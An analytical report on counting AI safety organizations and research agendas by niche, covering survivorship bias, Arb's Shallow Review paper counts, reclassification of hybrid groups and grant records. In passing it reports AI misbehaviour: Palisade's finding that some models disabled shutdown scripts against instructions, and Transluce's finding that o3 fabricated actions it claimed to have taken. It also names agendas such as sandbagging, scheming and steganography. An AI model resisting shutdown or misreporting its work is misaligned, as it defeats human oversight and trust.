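A list of active organizations leaves out those that have closed, which makes recent years look busier than earlier ones. Suppose founders start 20 organizations every year and a tenth of all organizations close each year. Of the 20 founded ten years ago, about seven survive. Someone reading a current directory would think that the number of foundings per year had nearly tripled in a decade, when it had stayed at 20.

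This is survivorship bias, and for steady growth its size is easy to work out. If a fraction *c* of organizations closes each year and a list omits all of them, then

apparent growth factor = true growth factor / (1 − *c*)

If 10% of technical organizations had closed each year and McAleese had missed them all, the true growth rate would have been about 12% a year (1.24 × 0.9 − 1) instead of 24%. The real correction should be smaller, because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a column for the year of closure. But it lists only three closed organizations, including the well-known Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Future of Humanity Institute. Small groups that closed earlier are probably missing.

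Survivorship also distorts each niche's share of the field if organizations close faster in some niches than in others. Suppose founders started ten evaluation groups and ten theory groups in 2023, and one evaluation group and five theory groups had closed by 2026. A directory would then list nine evaluation groups and five theory groups, and evaluations would seem to have attracted 64% of founders instead of half. Evaluation groups might well last longer, since they can sell their services to AI companies while theory groups depend on grants, but this is a guess. Someone could test it by adding founding dates, closing dates and niches to the map's graveyard.

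Some organizations would be hard to count even with a careful record of closures. In September 2023 the nonprofit Ought, which worked on using AI to improve reasoning, sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. Counting Elicit as a safety organization founded in 2023 adds a new organization staffed largely by people who were already in the field. Ought never formally closed, and in March 2026 the map still listed it under empirical research.

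## Yearly reviews that sort the field by research agenda

The "Shallow review" series, which began in 2023, sorts technical safety work by what people are working on, whereas McAleese and the volunteers behind the AISafety.com map counted organizations. Arb Research, the consultancy behind the series, published the third edition in December 2025. A typical entry has a short summary, some researchers' names, critiques, funders, the year's papers and posts, and a guess at the number of staff. The compilers call the reviews shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

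The first edition already contains the view that some niches were full. Its lead author wrote, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people by then, though he granted that it was a good way into the field and had many ready-made projects.

### Research agendas as the unit

A research agenda is a line of work that several papers, and often several organizations, share. According to *Methodology*, the notes to the 2025 edition, the work in an agenda may have similar methods, similar aims, or just the same leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organized, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a model that carry out particular computations. Others have no leader, and the largest of these is "iterative alignment", the repeated training that companies use to make a model follow instructions and behave acceptably.

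Many organizations can work on the same agenda. McAleese listed only two organizations under AI control, with 11 FTEs between them, but the 2025 review's entry on control lists Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An organization can also appear under several agendas. Truthful AI, for example, appears under emergent misalignment (the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave generally), character training, and the study of strange model behaviour.

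Sorting by agenda works well for organizations that span several niches, such as DeepMind and Apollo Research, because nobody has to choose a single label for them. But it means a count of agendas can't be converted into a count of organizations. The reviews also don't systematically record when organizations started, so they can show where published work is concentrated but not whether newer organizations chose different niches from older ones.

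Agendas also vary widely in size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists half a full-time equivalent (FTE) working on formalizing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and more than 1,000 on iterative alignment. Several of the other agendas it lists are in fact single organizations. In 2025 the team sorted more by type of solution and less by who was leading the work.

### How the team made the 2025 edition

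The 2023 edition included anything its lead author had heard of, as long as at least one person had worked on it recently. In 2024 the compilers collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They also searched preprints and conference papers, but they still included whatever seemed relevant to them. Stephen McAleese co-wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* with four others, so his own list and this series are not fully independent.

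The 2025 search was much wider. The team collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. It added all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, link collections published by four people, several conference and workshop pages, and whatever it had come across on Twitter that year. Searching for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which the team removed.

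The team drafted a list of agendas from the previous edition, its own knowledge and the first papers it found. It collected a few hundred links by hand, then wrote programs to fetch more. It used language models to extract details, discard irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each of the rest. Because the models systematically missed relevant work, the team kept the filter cautious about discarding links, went through everything that passed it, and sorted the links again by hand. It also tried automatic clustering and having a model revise the list of agendas, but neither worked well.

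The review included roughly 700 to 800 of about 3,300 candidate links. Team members divided about 70 agendas among themselves and split or merged many of them as they worked. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

After the review was published, someone from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment team, pointed out that the entry on the company's work gave invented titles to three correct links and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. The number of papers in the entry was still right, but the errors are a reason to check individual entries before relying on them.

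### Evaluations and interpretability in 2025

In 2023 and 2024, evaluations were part of a section called "Understand existing models". In 2025 the team gave them a top-level section because there was so much work on them, and divided them into 12 agendas, up from three in 2024. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) gives the number of papers in each agenda, and the table below compares these counts with those for the same edition's interpretability agendas. The counts include some blog posts.

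| Evaluations | Papers | Interpretability | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | Sparse coding | 44 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | Reverse engineering | 33 |
| Other evaluations | 20 | Other interpretability | 19 |
| Autonomy | 13 | Activation engineering | 15 |
| Deception | 13 | Learning dynamics | 14 |
| Situational and self-awareness | 11 | Structure of representations | 13 |
| Sandbagging | 9 | Data attribution | 12 |
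| Scheming | 7 | Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 6 | Monitoring concepts | 11 |
| Progress towards human-level AI | 5 | Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Steganography | 5 | Model diffing | 9 |
| Self-replication | 3 | Human inductive biases | 6 |
| | | Causal abstractions | 3 |
| | | Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |
| **Total** | **183** | **Total** | **202** |

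Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and steganography means hiding information in ordinary-looking output. Sparse coding breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Reverse engineering is the attempt to work out the algorithm a model has learned, and model diffing is the study of what changes inside a model during further training.

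The four largest agendas in the review are red-teaming, sparse coding, capability evaluations and reverse engineering, and all four are in niches that people call crowded. Together, the evaluation and interpretability sections have 385 of the 772 papers listed by agenda, or 50%. Black-box safety, which tries to understand and control a model's behaviour mostly without looking inside it, has 222. Theory has 65, work on many interacting AI systems or people has 62, using AI to solve alignment has 25, and designs meant to be safe by construction have 13. Another 54 papers are listed under individual companies.

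The share is higher than on McAleese's technical list, where evaluations and interpretability account for 35% of the FTEs and 19% of the organizations. One likely reason is that McAleese put whole organizations such as DeepMind in his miscellaneous category, while the Arb team could classify those organizations' papers individually.

The 772 include some papers more than once. For example, an OpenAI paper on "persona features" appears under both character training and emergent misalignment. The 50% also depends on the review's scope. Arb left out computer security, so the AI security start-ups that Kidd listed are mostly missing, and adding them would lower the share. Arb also left out general tests of capabilities, and adding those would raise it.

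By the index used earlier, the papers are spread over an effective 4.5 of the review's seven subject sections, or an effective 42 of its 74 agendas. Researchers who test for sandbagging and those who test for knowledge of biological weapons both do "evaluation" but may have little else in common, so the larger figure isn't just a result of dividing the field more finely.

The section on interacting systems is some evidence against the claim about newcomers. The lead author added it in 2025 because many people who had recently joined the field were taking this approach, so newcomers were evidently not all going into evaluations or interpretability. However, the section has only a third as many papers as the one on evaluations.

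### Staff estimates for single agendas

In 2023 the review listed about 63 FTEs for evaluations, including 13 at ARC Evals, and about 80 for the complete reverse engineering of models. In 2024 it listed "100+" each for evaluations and a more loosely defined kind of mechanistic interpretability. It listed 10–50 each for red-teaming and sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. Concept-based interpretability, which looks for high-level ideas in a model instead of small mechanisms, had 10–100.

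These ranges are too wide to show which niche had more staff or which was growing faster. They also overlap, because the compilers used the main interpretability entry as a catch-all. McAleese's 2025 figures of 100 for evaluations and 122 for interpretability are similar in size, but he helped write the 2024 edition, so this is weak confirmation.

The 2024 edition put iterative alignment at more than 1,000 FTEs, and the 2025 edition put it at more than 500 "in some sense". These guesses are too rough to show that the number fell.

 

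McAleese left most of these people out because they aren't on full-time safety teams. Adding 500 of them to his technical list would cut the share of evaluations and interpretability from 35% to about 20%, so how concentrated the field looks depends partly on whether the ordinary work of making a product behave as intended counts as safety.

Staff and papers can also give very different impressions of an agenda, as some of the 2025 estimates show.

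| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | 18 |
| Safeguards | 100+ | 6 |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 | 8 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Model values | 30 | 14 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
| Unlearning | 10–50 | 18 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 17 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |

Safeguards here are filters and monitors that run alongside a model in use. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a model. On these estimates, research on emergent misalignment produced at least five times as many papers per person as research on safeguards.

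The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) covers the use of simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems. It lists 30–60 FTEs but only three papers, one of which has 35 authors, so counting papers is a poor way to estimate staff. Counting the names in the entry would be no better, because they include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to work on this agenda full-time.

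### Wider searches and work that is easy to publish

The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team says it searched harder and the field grew. It estimates that the field grew by around 20% a year, which alone would have raised 300 links to 360. The wider search must account for most of the remaining increase, a factor of about 2.2, unless each researcher also began publishing much more. The new top-level section therefore shows that there was a lot of evaluation work in 2025, but not how much of it was new.

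The team tried to include early work that is hard to assess, but admits that it mostly captured "things you can write a paper on already". This probably inflates the share of evaluations and interpretability, because testing a released model can produce a paper within months, while theoretical work may take years to produce anything publishable. The review also misses confidential tests of unreleased models, which lowers the share of evaluations. The reviews alone are not enough to work out the net effect.

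The search terms may also have affected the count. A university paper on getting past a chatbot's safeguards might use the phrase "LLM safety" or "robustness" and never mention "AI safety". The search would probably have missed it unless one of its authors was among the 120 researchers or someone had linked to it. If there are many such papers, the count of 57 for red-teaming is too low.

### One agenda in three editions

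The team also changed its main categories. In 2023 and 2024, the first two sections were about understanding models and controlling them. In 2025, the main division was between black-box work, on a model's behaviour, and white-box work, on its internals. This change affects comparisons between years for topics such as activation engineering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs in order to change its output. Anthropic's researchers did this when they strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge pattern.

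The 2023 edition listed activation engineering twice, under interpretability with about 15 FTEs and under control with about 20. Both entries cited the same research, so adding them would count many of the same people twice. The 2024 edition listed it only under control, with "10+?" FTEs. The 2025 edition listed it under interpretability again, with 15 papers, and listed four more papers in the black-box section under a closely related agenda called "steering".

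Activation engineering moved out of the interpretability section in 2024 and returned in 2025, although researchers were doing much the same work throughout. Counting its 15 papers as control research again would lower interpretability's share in 2025 from 26% to 24%.

The evaluations section has a similar problem. In 2024 it included the search for odd behaviour in models, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. The 2025 review put nine papers of this kind in its black-box section. Returning them to evaluations would raise the evaluations share from 24% to 25%. Both shifts are small compared with the effect of the wider search, but they occur in addition to it, and the compilers expect to change the categories again.

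### Inactive agendas and silent organizations

Each recent edition ends with a list of agendas or organizations that had no public output that year, and a "graveyard" of those known to be inactive. In 2025 the team first asked people from most of these agendas whether it had missed anything. The first list partly makes up for the bias towards published work, because it shows some active groups that a count of papers would miss. But nobody can use it to correct the shares without knowing those groups' sizes and niches.

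In 2024 one of the two agendas without public output was Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant getting a model to think out loud and checking its reasoning for signs of danger. A year later chain-of-thought monitoring, which is much the same idea, had 17 papers. Work on a problem can therefore grow under a new name after the original agenda disappears.

The 2024 graveyard had five main entries: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agent foundations, OpenAI's earlier safety teams, David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, and a Prague group's work on interactions between language models. None was mainly an interpretability group, and only the Prague project had ever appeared under evaluations. This fits the guess that evaluation groups last longer than theory groups, but five cases are too few to test it.

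Several of the five were not really closures either. Krueger's group had a new entry at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and some of the agent foundations researchers continued elsewhere. The compilers listed only the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team as dead. A reader objected that the whole team had gone, but accepted the reply that others were still pursuing its agenda.

The compilers can also omit an agenda by mistake. Steve Byrnes's work on how the brain produces social instincts, and how AI might use something similar, was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 one. He pointed this out in a comment, and the compilers restored his entry.

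## How the choice of category changes the result

McAleese's list includes 30 organizations founded from 2023 to 2025, with an estimated 243 full-time equivalent staff. He put seven of them under interpretability, six under LLM safety, four under AI security, three under evaluations and ten in smaller categories. Interpretability has the most organizations, but evaluations has the most staff. He gave each organization only one label, though for several of them another label fits at least as well.

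### What five disputed organizations do

Five organizations counted in other categories are the most likely to be evaluators or red-teamers. Four are in AI security (Palisade Research, Gray Swan, Virtue AI and Realm Labs), and the fifth is Transluce, which McAleese put under interpretability.

Palisade Research mostly tests models. Its donation appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, describes entering GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions, where the model finished 25th and beat 93% of the human competitors. Palisade also found that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, even after researchers had told them not to. These experiments are evaluations. Its job advertisement, *LLM Red Teaming Researcher*, describes similar work: choosing a question about a model's safety, deciding how to measure the answer, running the experiment and publishing it. Palisade also briefs members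 of Congress and makes videos, but a list of technical organizations has no category for either.

Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells both testing and protection, and calls itself a "security evaluator". *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes three products. Shade attacks a customer's models automatically, Arena is a permanent competition in which thousands of people try to break models, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour in models already in use. Gray Swan trains Cygnal on attacks collected in Arena, so its protection also depends on red-teaming.

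Only one of Virtue AI's three products tests models. According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), that product looks for weaknesses such as privacy leaks and jailbreaks, while the other two are guardrails, which stop a model or an AI agent from doing what a customer's rules forbid. Virtue AI describes the three together as a security and compliance platform for businesses.

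Realm Labs is closer to interpretability than to evaluations. Its product Prism monitors a model's internal activity as it runs. NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox* (2026), an article by another security company, describes a demonstration in which someone types "I want to kill a child" and Prism's readings for violence and refusal jump. When the person adds the word "process", making this an ordinary remark about software, the refusal reading drops away. Realm's other products are a firewall for AI systems and a tool for protecting data. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026), by a firm of industry analysts, also describes Realm's work as monitoring how AI is "thinking", and Realm's founder discussed interpretability as a security tool on the podcast SecuritySenses. Realm did red-team its own product by inviting the public to attack a chatbot it was defending, and more than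 100 people made over 2,000 attempts.

Transluce fits more than one category. When it launched in October 2024, it released tools for understanding both the internal representations of language models and their behaviour. In a later fundraising appeal, Transluce lists a platform for analysing how AI agents behave, which more than 25 organizations have used, and a pre-release test of OpenAI's o3 model, which found that o3 often made up actions it claimed to have taken. It also describes new interpretability methods, including one that trains models to explain their internal activity in words.

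### Moving them to evaluations

The table treats evaluations and red-teaming as a single category. It shows how many of the 30 organizations fall into the main categories as more of the five move into the combined category.

| Organizations moved | Evaluations and red-teaming | Interpretability | LLM safety | AI security | Effective number of niches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7.4 |
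| Palisade, Gray Swan | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Palisade, Gray Swan, Transluce | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7.3 |
| All five | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6.1 |

If all five organizations move to evaluations, that category goes from fourth place to first. But the evidence clearly supports moving only Palisade and Gray Swan, which leaves interpretability ahead by seven to five. Moving Transluce as well is defensible and would produce a three-way tie for first. Virtue AI should stay in AI security because most of its products protect models rather than test them. Realm Labs should either stay there too or move to interpretability, and that move would extend interpretability's lead.

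The effective number of niches hardly changes between the first three rows, although the lead goes from interpretability alone to a tie.

Classifying Transluce as an evaluator or an interpretability group doesn't affect the claim about newcomers, because the claim covers both niches. Moving Palisade and Gray Swan into these niches raises the combined total from 10 to 12 of the 30 organizations, and from 68% to 72% of the FTEs. Comparing these figures with those for the older organizations would require checking all 39 of them just as closely, since some probably also do red-teaming under other labels.

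These moves also mostly go in one direction, because the five organizations all looked like possible evaluators. A search of the evaluation and LLM safety categories might likewise find overlooked interpretability work. A fair re-sort would examine all 30.

### Leaving out the government institute

The AI Security Institute has 50 of the 100 evaluation FTEs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023, including tests of their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. A job seeker would want to count the institute because it employs evaluators, but a count of the niches private founders chose should leave it out.

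Without the institute, 193 FTEs remain. Evaluations fall from 41% of the total to 26%, and interpretability rises from 27% to 34%, becoming the largest category. Consistency would also require dropping ARIA, a British government research agency on the list, but it has only one FTE, so the percentages stay the same.

The table shows how this decision combines with the moves above. The figures are shares of newcomers' FTEs.

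| Organizations moved | Evaluations, with institute | Interpretability, with institute | Evaluations, without | Interpretability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 27% | 26% | 34% |
| Palisade, Gray Swan | 45% | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| Palisade, Gray Swan, Transluce | 51% | 21% | 38% | 26% |
| All five | 55% | 21% | 43% | 26% |

With the institute included, evaluations have the most staff in every row. Some of the institute's staff do other research, but evaluations would still lead if only 16 of its 50 people worked on them, because the two private evaluators on the list, METR and Apollo Research, have 50 FTEs between them and interpretability has 65.

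Without the institute, the order depends on how Transluce's 15 FTEs are counted and on staff estimates that look too low. The list gives Palisade six FTEs, but its website names 18 people. Nine have research or technical titles, and the others include a treasurer, two operations managers and the head of policy. If Palisade and Gray Swan count as evaluators and the institute is left out, evaluations have 62 FTEs with only Palisade's research and technical staff, and 71 with everyone on its website. Interpretability has 65, so which niche is larger depends on whether operations staff count as AI safety staff.

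Virtue AI had a team of 20 in April 2025 and planned to grow to about 50 that year, according to Axios. McAleese's list, made five months later, gives it three FTEs. He may have counted only people doing research, or guessed too low. Using 20 instead of three would raise the staff in AI security from 18 to 35, moving that category ahead of LLM safety and the miscellaneous category.

### Dividing hybrid organizations

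A hybrid doesn't have to go into a single niche. In fractional counting, each organization counts as one in total, divided among niches according to how much of its work falls in each:

*N*ₖ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢₖ, where Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ = 1 for every organization

*N*ₖ is the count for niche *k*, and *w*ᵢₖ is the share of organization *i*'s work in that niche. The staff count for a niche is the sum of each organization's share multiplied by its number of full-time-equivalent staff.

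Transluce's budget shows how to divide an organization between niches and why doing so is hard. In its appeal for funds, Transluce planned to spend 60% of the money on expanding its existing research, 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks, 10% on governance, 10% on new research topics and 5% on overheads. The existing research includes both evaluation tools and interpretability, and the budget doesn't separate them. If half of that 60% goes to each, evaluations get 45 of the 95 percentage points left after overheads, or 0.47 of an organization. Interpretability gets 30 of the 95, or 0.32, and the remaining 0.21 goes to governance and new topics.

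The even split is an assumption. Transluce would count as 0.16 of an evaluator if all the existing research were interpretability, and 0.79 if all of it were evaluation work. Topic lists don't show the actual split. MATS's page on Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, lists six areas of focus, including evaluations and interpretability. Giving each area a sixth would assume that he spends as much time on forecasting as on evaluations, and that everyone at Transluce divides their time as he does.

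If the number of products roughly measures effort, two thirds of Gray Swan and one third of Virtue AI belong in evaluations and red-teaming. Palisade belongs there entirely, and Realm Labs stays in AI security. With Transluce split evenly, the 30 newcomers include 6.3 interpretability organizations, 6 in LLM safety and 5.5 in evaluations and red-teaming. Interpretability stays first, or at worst ties with LLM safety, however Transluce divides its existing research.

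Under the same fractions, evaluations has more staff than interpretability even without the government institute (34% of FTEs against 28%). Interpretability has slightly more organizations, but both leads are smaller than the likely errors in the data.

The AISafety.com map and the Arb team's reviews count a hybrid fully in every niche where it works. If Transluce, Gray Swan, Palisade and Virtue AI all count as evaluators or red-teamers, and Realm Labs also counts under interpretability, the totals are seven for evaluations and eight for interpretability. These totals are useful to a job seeker who wants to know how many employers might need a skill. They can't serve as shares of the field, because the categories add up to more than 30.

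McAleese's list may also count some people twice, because it has separate rows for Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and for Dawn Song, a co-founder of Virtue AI.

### Adding evaluators missing from the list

McAleese's list seems to omit several evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialized private evaluators, but SecureBio and Irregular are not on the list.

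Irregular belongs in the testing category. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) says it was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations the company runs to test whether models could help with cyberattacks. Irregular also works on defences, so a strict coder might call it a hybrid, but testing is clearly a large part of its work.

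The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is harder to place. In January 2026, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* described it as just founded, but its head, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that he had co-founded it the year before and was now launching it officially. It therefore belongs to 2025 if the count uses founding dates, and to 2026, outside the period, if it uses public launch dates. Its niche is also uncertain. Brundage called AVERI a think tank that wants to make outside audits of AI companies effective and universal, and added that it was "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though it planned some pilot audits. Someone labelling it at its launch could reasonably have chosen governance.

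Three other candidates, Meridian Labs, Haize Labs and SecureBio's AI team, need confirmed founding dates before they can count as newcomers. Meridian Labs is a nonprofit that maintains evaluation software, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and Haize Labs is a red-teaming start-up. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and built tests of whether models give people harmful biological abilities they would otherwise lack. A team can be newer than its organization, so a count also needs a rule about which founding date to use.

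Adding only Irregular gives four evaluators among 31 newcomers, and adding AVERI as well gives five among 32. If the other three also qualify, there are eight among 35, one more than interpretability has. Evaluations need fewer additions to catch up if Palisade and Gray Swan are also moved into the category. With those moves and Irregular added, evaluations have six organizations and interpretability has seven, and adding AVERI would make them equal.

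This is still weak evidence that evaluations are the largest niche. The additions came from a search for missing evaluators, and an equally thorough search for missing interpretability start-ups would presumably find some. Adding the AI security companies that Kidd named would also change the counts. A fair correction would require searching every niche equally hard, for example by checking the same funders' portfolios and training programmes for each.

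### Catch-all categories

Six of the 30 newcomers are classed as LLM safety, but that label describes the type of system they study, not what they do with it. Most evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability research now also involves large language models. If all six were mainly evaluators, evaluations would have nine organizations, two more than interpretability. If all six did interpretability, that niche would have 13. The six have only 20 FTEs between them, so reclassifying them would change the staff figures much less.

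The miscellaneous category matters mainly for the older organizations. It combines organizations that work in several niches with those that do unusual work, so a reader can't tell which kind an organization is. Labeling them "several niches" and "other niche" would have distinguished them without any more research.

Giving each organization a single label can put similar companies in different categories. McAleese filed Anthropic under interpretability, OpenAI under LLM safety and Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, although all three do many kinds of safety work. Anthropic, for instance, also built Petri, a tool for assessing how models behave.

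A consistent rule would change the comparison with older organizations. If all three companies go into the miscellaneous category, evaluations and interpretability make up 4% of the older organizations' FTEs instead of 15%. If all the companies' safety staff count towards the two niches, the share rises to 26%. Both figures are far below the newcomers' 68%, so the newcomers' staff are more concentrated in these niches under either rule. Classifying each team separately would be better still, but outsiders rarely know how large the teams are.

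### Organizations that change direction

An organization's label can become outdated within a year. Transluce launched with tools for looking inside models and now puts more emphasis on evaluation. It also helped set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that sets common standards. Many of the disputes over Transluce's category are about which date to use. For a count of what founders chose, its 2024 label matters more, and interpretability is a reasonable choice, though its launch letter already mentioned tools for outside evaluators. For a count of where people work now, evaluations fits better.

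AVERI has also moved towards testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini that AVERI had run by August 2026. AVERI's questions and Google's model went into a secure computing environment in encrypted form, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never got a copy of the model. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Someone categorizing AVERI will call it a think tank if they go by its launch announcement, but an evaluator if they go by this test.

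Virtue AI may have changed even more. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that three of its four co-founders and some of its staff were joining Meta. Virtue AI still counts as an organization founded in 2024, but a new list of current staff should show those people at Meta.

A count can handle such changes by giving each organization two labels, one for its first year and one for the present. Comparing the labels would also show whether organizations that start in other niches tend to move into evaluations, which can't be seen from a single label. Transluce and AVERI both fit that pattern, but two examples are too few to call it a trend.

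### Where red-teaming belongs

Red-teaming could reasonably go under evaluations, robustness or security. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* describes it as a form of testing, which makes it evaluation. The Arb team's 2025 review also puts it under evaluations, and so do Brundage and colleagues, who discuss it alongside benchmarks as a method outside assessors use.

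The case for counting red-teaming as security work is that it resembles penetration testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that if penetration testers break in easily, the defences are weak, but if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Red-teaming a model has the same limit, whereas an ordinary capability test gives a score that researchers can compare between models. Red-teaming and capability testing also require different skills, since a good attacker looks for unexpected routes and a good test designer tries to measure the same thing every time.

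Robustness research tries to make models harder to break, and researchers attack models to test whether a defence works. The MATS page lists "Adversarial Robustness and Safeguards" separately from "Capability and Propensity Evaluations", and red-teaming could go under either. One workable rule is to classify the work by how the results are used. It is evaluation if an evaluator uses the attacks to tell a developer or the public how safe a model is, and robustness or security if a company uses them to train a filter. Gray Swan uses the same attacks for both purposes, so it is a hybrid under this rule.

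The classification of red-teaming affects the count of papers more than the count of organizations. Moving the 57 red-teaming papers in Arb's 2025 review to security or robustness would cut evaluations from 183 papers to 126, or from 24% of the total to 16%. Interpretability would still have 202. Gray Swan is the only newcomer on McAleese's list that is mainly a red-teaming organization, so a separate category would have one newcomer.

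The safest choice is to label red-teaming separately and add it to other categories only when calculating totals, so that readers can decide whether to count it as evaluation.

### What a count should publish

Relabeling a few organizations can change which niche comes first, so a published count should include enough information for someone else to repeat it under different rules.

A count of AI safety organizations should have an inclusion rule that covers government bodies, company teams, university groups and businesses with only a partial interest in safety. Virtue AI, for example, is hard to classify. Its founders' examples of AI failures include an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer about a discount, which is hardly a serious harm from advanced AI, but the company also sells to leading AI developers. The rule should also define a founding date, so that it is clear whether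 AVERI counts, and specify whether staff numbers include people in operations and communications.

A coding guide should define each niche, give examples, and say how to classify hybrids and organizations that have changed direction. It should also name the evidence for each label, such as recent publications, products or a budget. A coder might label Transluce an oversight group based on its mission statement but an interpretability lab based on its papers.

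A second person should then label the same organizations without seeing the first person's answers. The 50 researchers who checked Arb's 2025 review did something less demanding, because they looked at entries that the team had already sorted. Two coders will agree on some labels by luck, and a standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the fraction of organizations on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. If both coders put the same share of organizations in each niche, *p*ₑ equals the concentration index H, which is 0.14 for McAleese's newcomers. Agreement on 24 of the 30 would then give κ = (0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.77. With a few broad categories and an H of 0.5, the same 24 agreements would give a κ of 0.6, because the coders would reach more of them by chance.

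Anyone counting organizations should also report the results under other reasonable rules, at least with and without government bodies, with hybrid organizations counted whole and divided between categories, and with red-teaming included in evaluations and excluded from them. Publishing the data lets readers who disagree with the categories sort the same material again. McAleese published his whole table, and the Arb team released its code and all 3,300 candidate links.

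## Grant records as a measure of where organizations work

Anyone labelling Transluce or Palisade Research by niche has to infer what the organization does from its products, papers and announcements. A grant record adds the funder's own short description of what the money was for, with a date and an amount. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, publishes many of its grants, including those it made as Open Philanthropy, so anyone can total them by niche.

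### From a database to a count

A typical grant record gives the recipient, month, amount, fund and a purpose of one to three sentences. To turn these records into a count, a researcher chooses the funds, removes policy and training grants, assigns each remaining grant to a niche based on its purpose, and adds up the grants, recipients or dollars in each niche. Policy and training grants have to be removed because Coefficient's AI fund supports governance and "capacity building" as well as technical research, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

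The name of the fund is an unreliable filter. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* reproduces the record of a grant of about $1 million to ARENA, which trains engineers for technical safety work. Open Philanthropy filed it under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so a count based on the AI fund misses it. This matters only if the count is meant to include training. Other grants are hard to classify even when the record states their purpose. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford about $5.4 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis that helps governments and others to govern AI.

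The data can also be wrong before anyone categorizes the grants. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, collected records of 107 AI grants from the funder's website, but the downloadable file labeled only three grants as AI.

The best-known count by niche is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the source of the 68% figure for evaluations and benchmarking in 2024. Its author spent a few hours on the database, categorized most grants by name alone, and warned that there were "definitely errors". Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for benchmarks. Technical funding outside evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

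The 68% was a share of $28 million, calculated before the year ended. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety giving in 2024 at $46 million. If both totals cover the same kinds of grant, the analysis is missing $18 million, and the true share for evaluations could be from 41% (if none of the missing money went to them) to 80% (if all of it did). Evaluations were probably the largest category that year, but "two thirds" is more precise than the data allow.

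### Ten grants, coded

The ten grants below come from the web pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. They illustrate the coding and are not a representative sample.

The interpretability grants are the easiest to assign to a niche. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million over four years so that Nora Belrose could study interpretability and hire assistants. Another Open Philanthropy grant pays for David Bau's work at Northeastern University on interpreting language models. The Open Philanthropy grant for Atticus Geiger's group is slightly harder to assign, because it covers course materials and a mentorship programme as well as interpretability research, and the record doesn't show how the money is divided among them.

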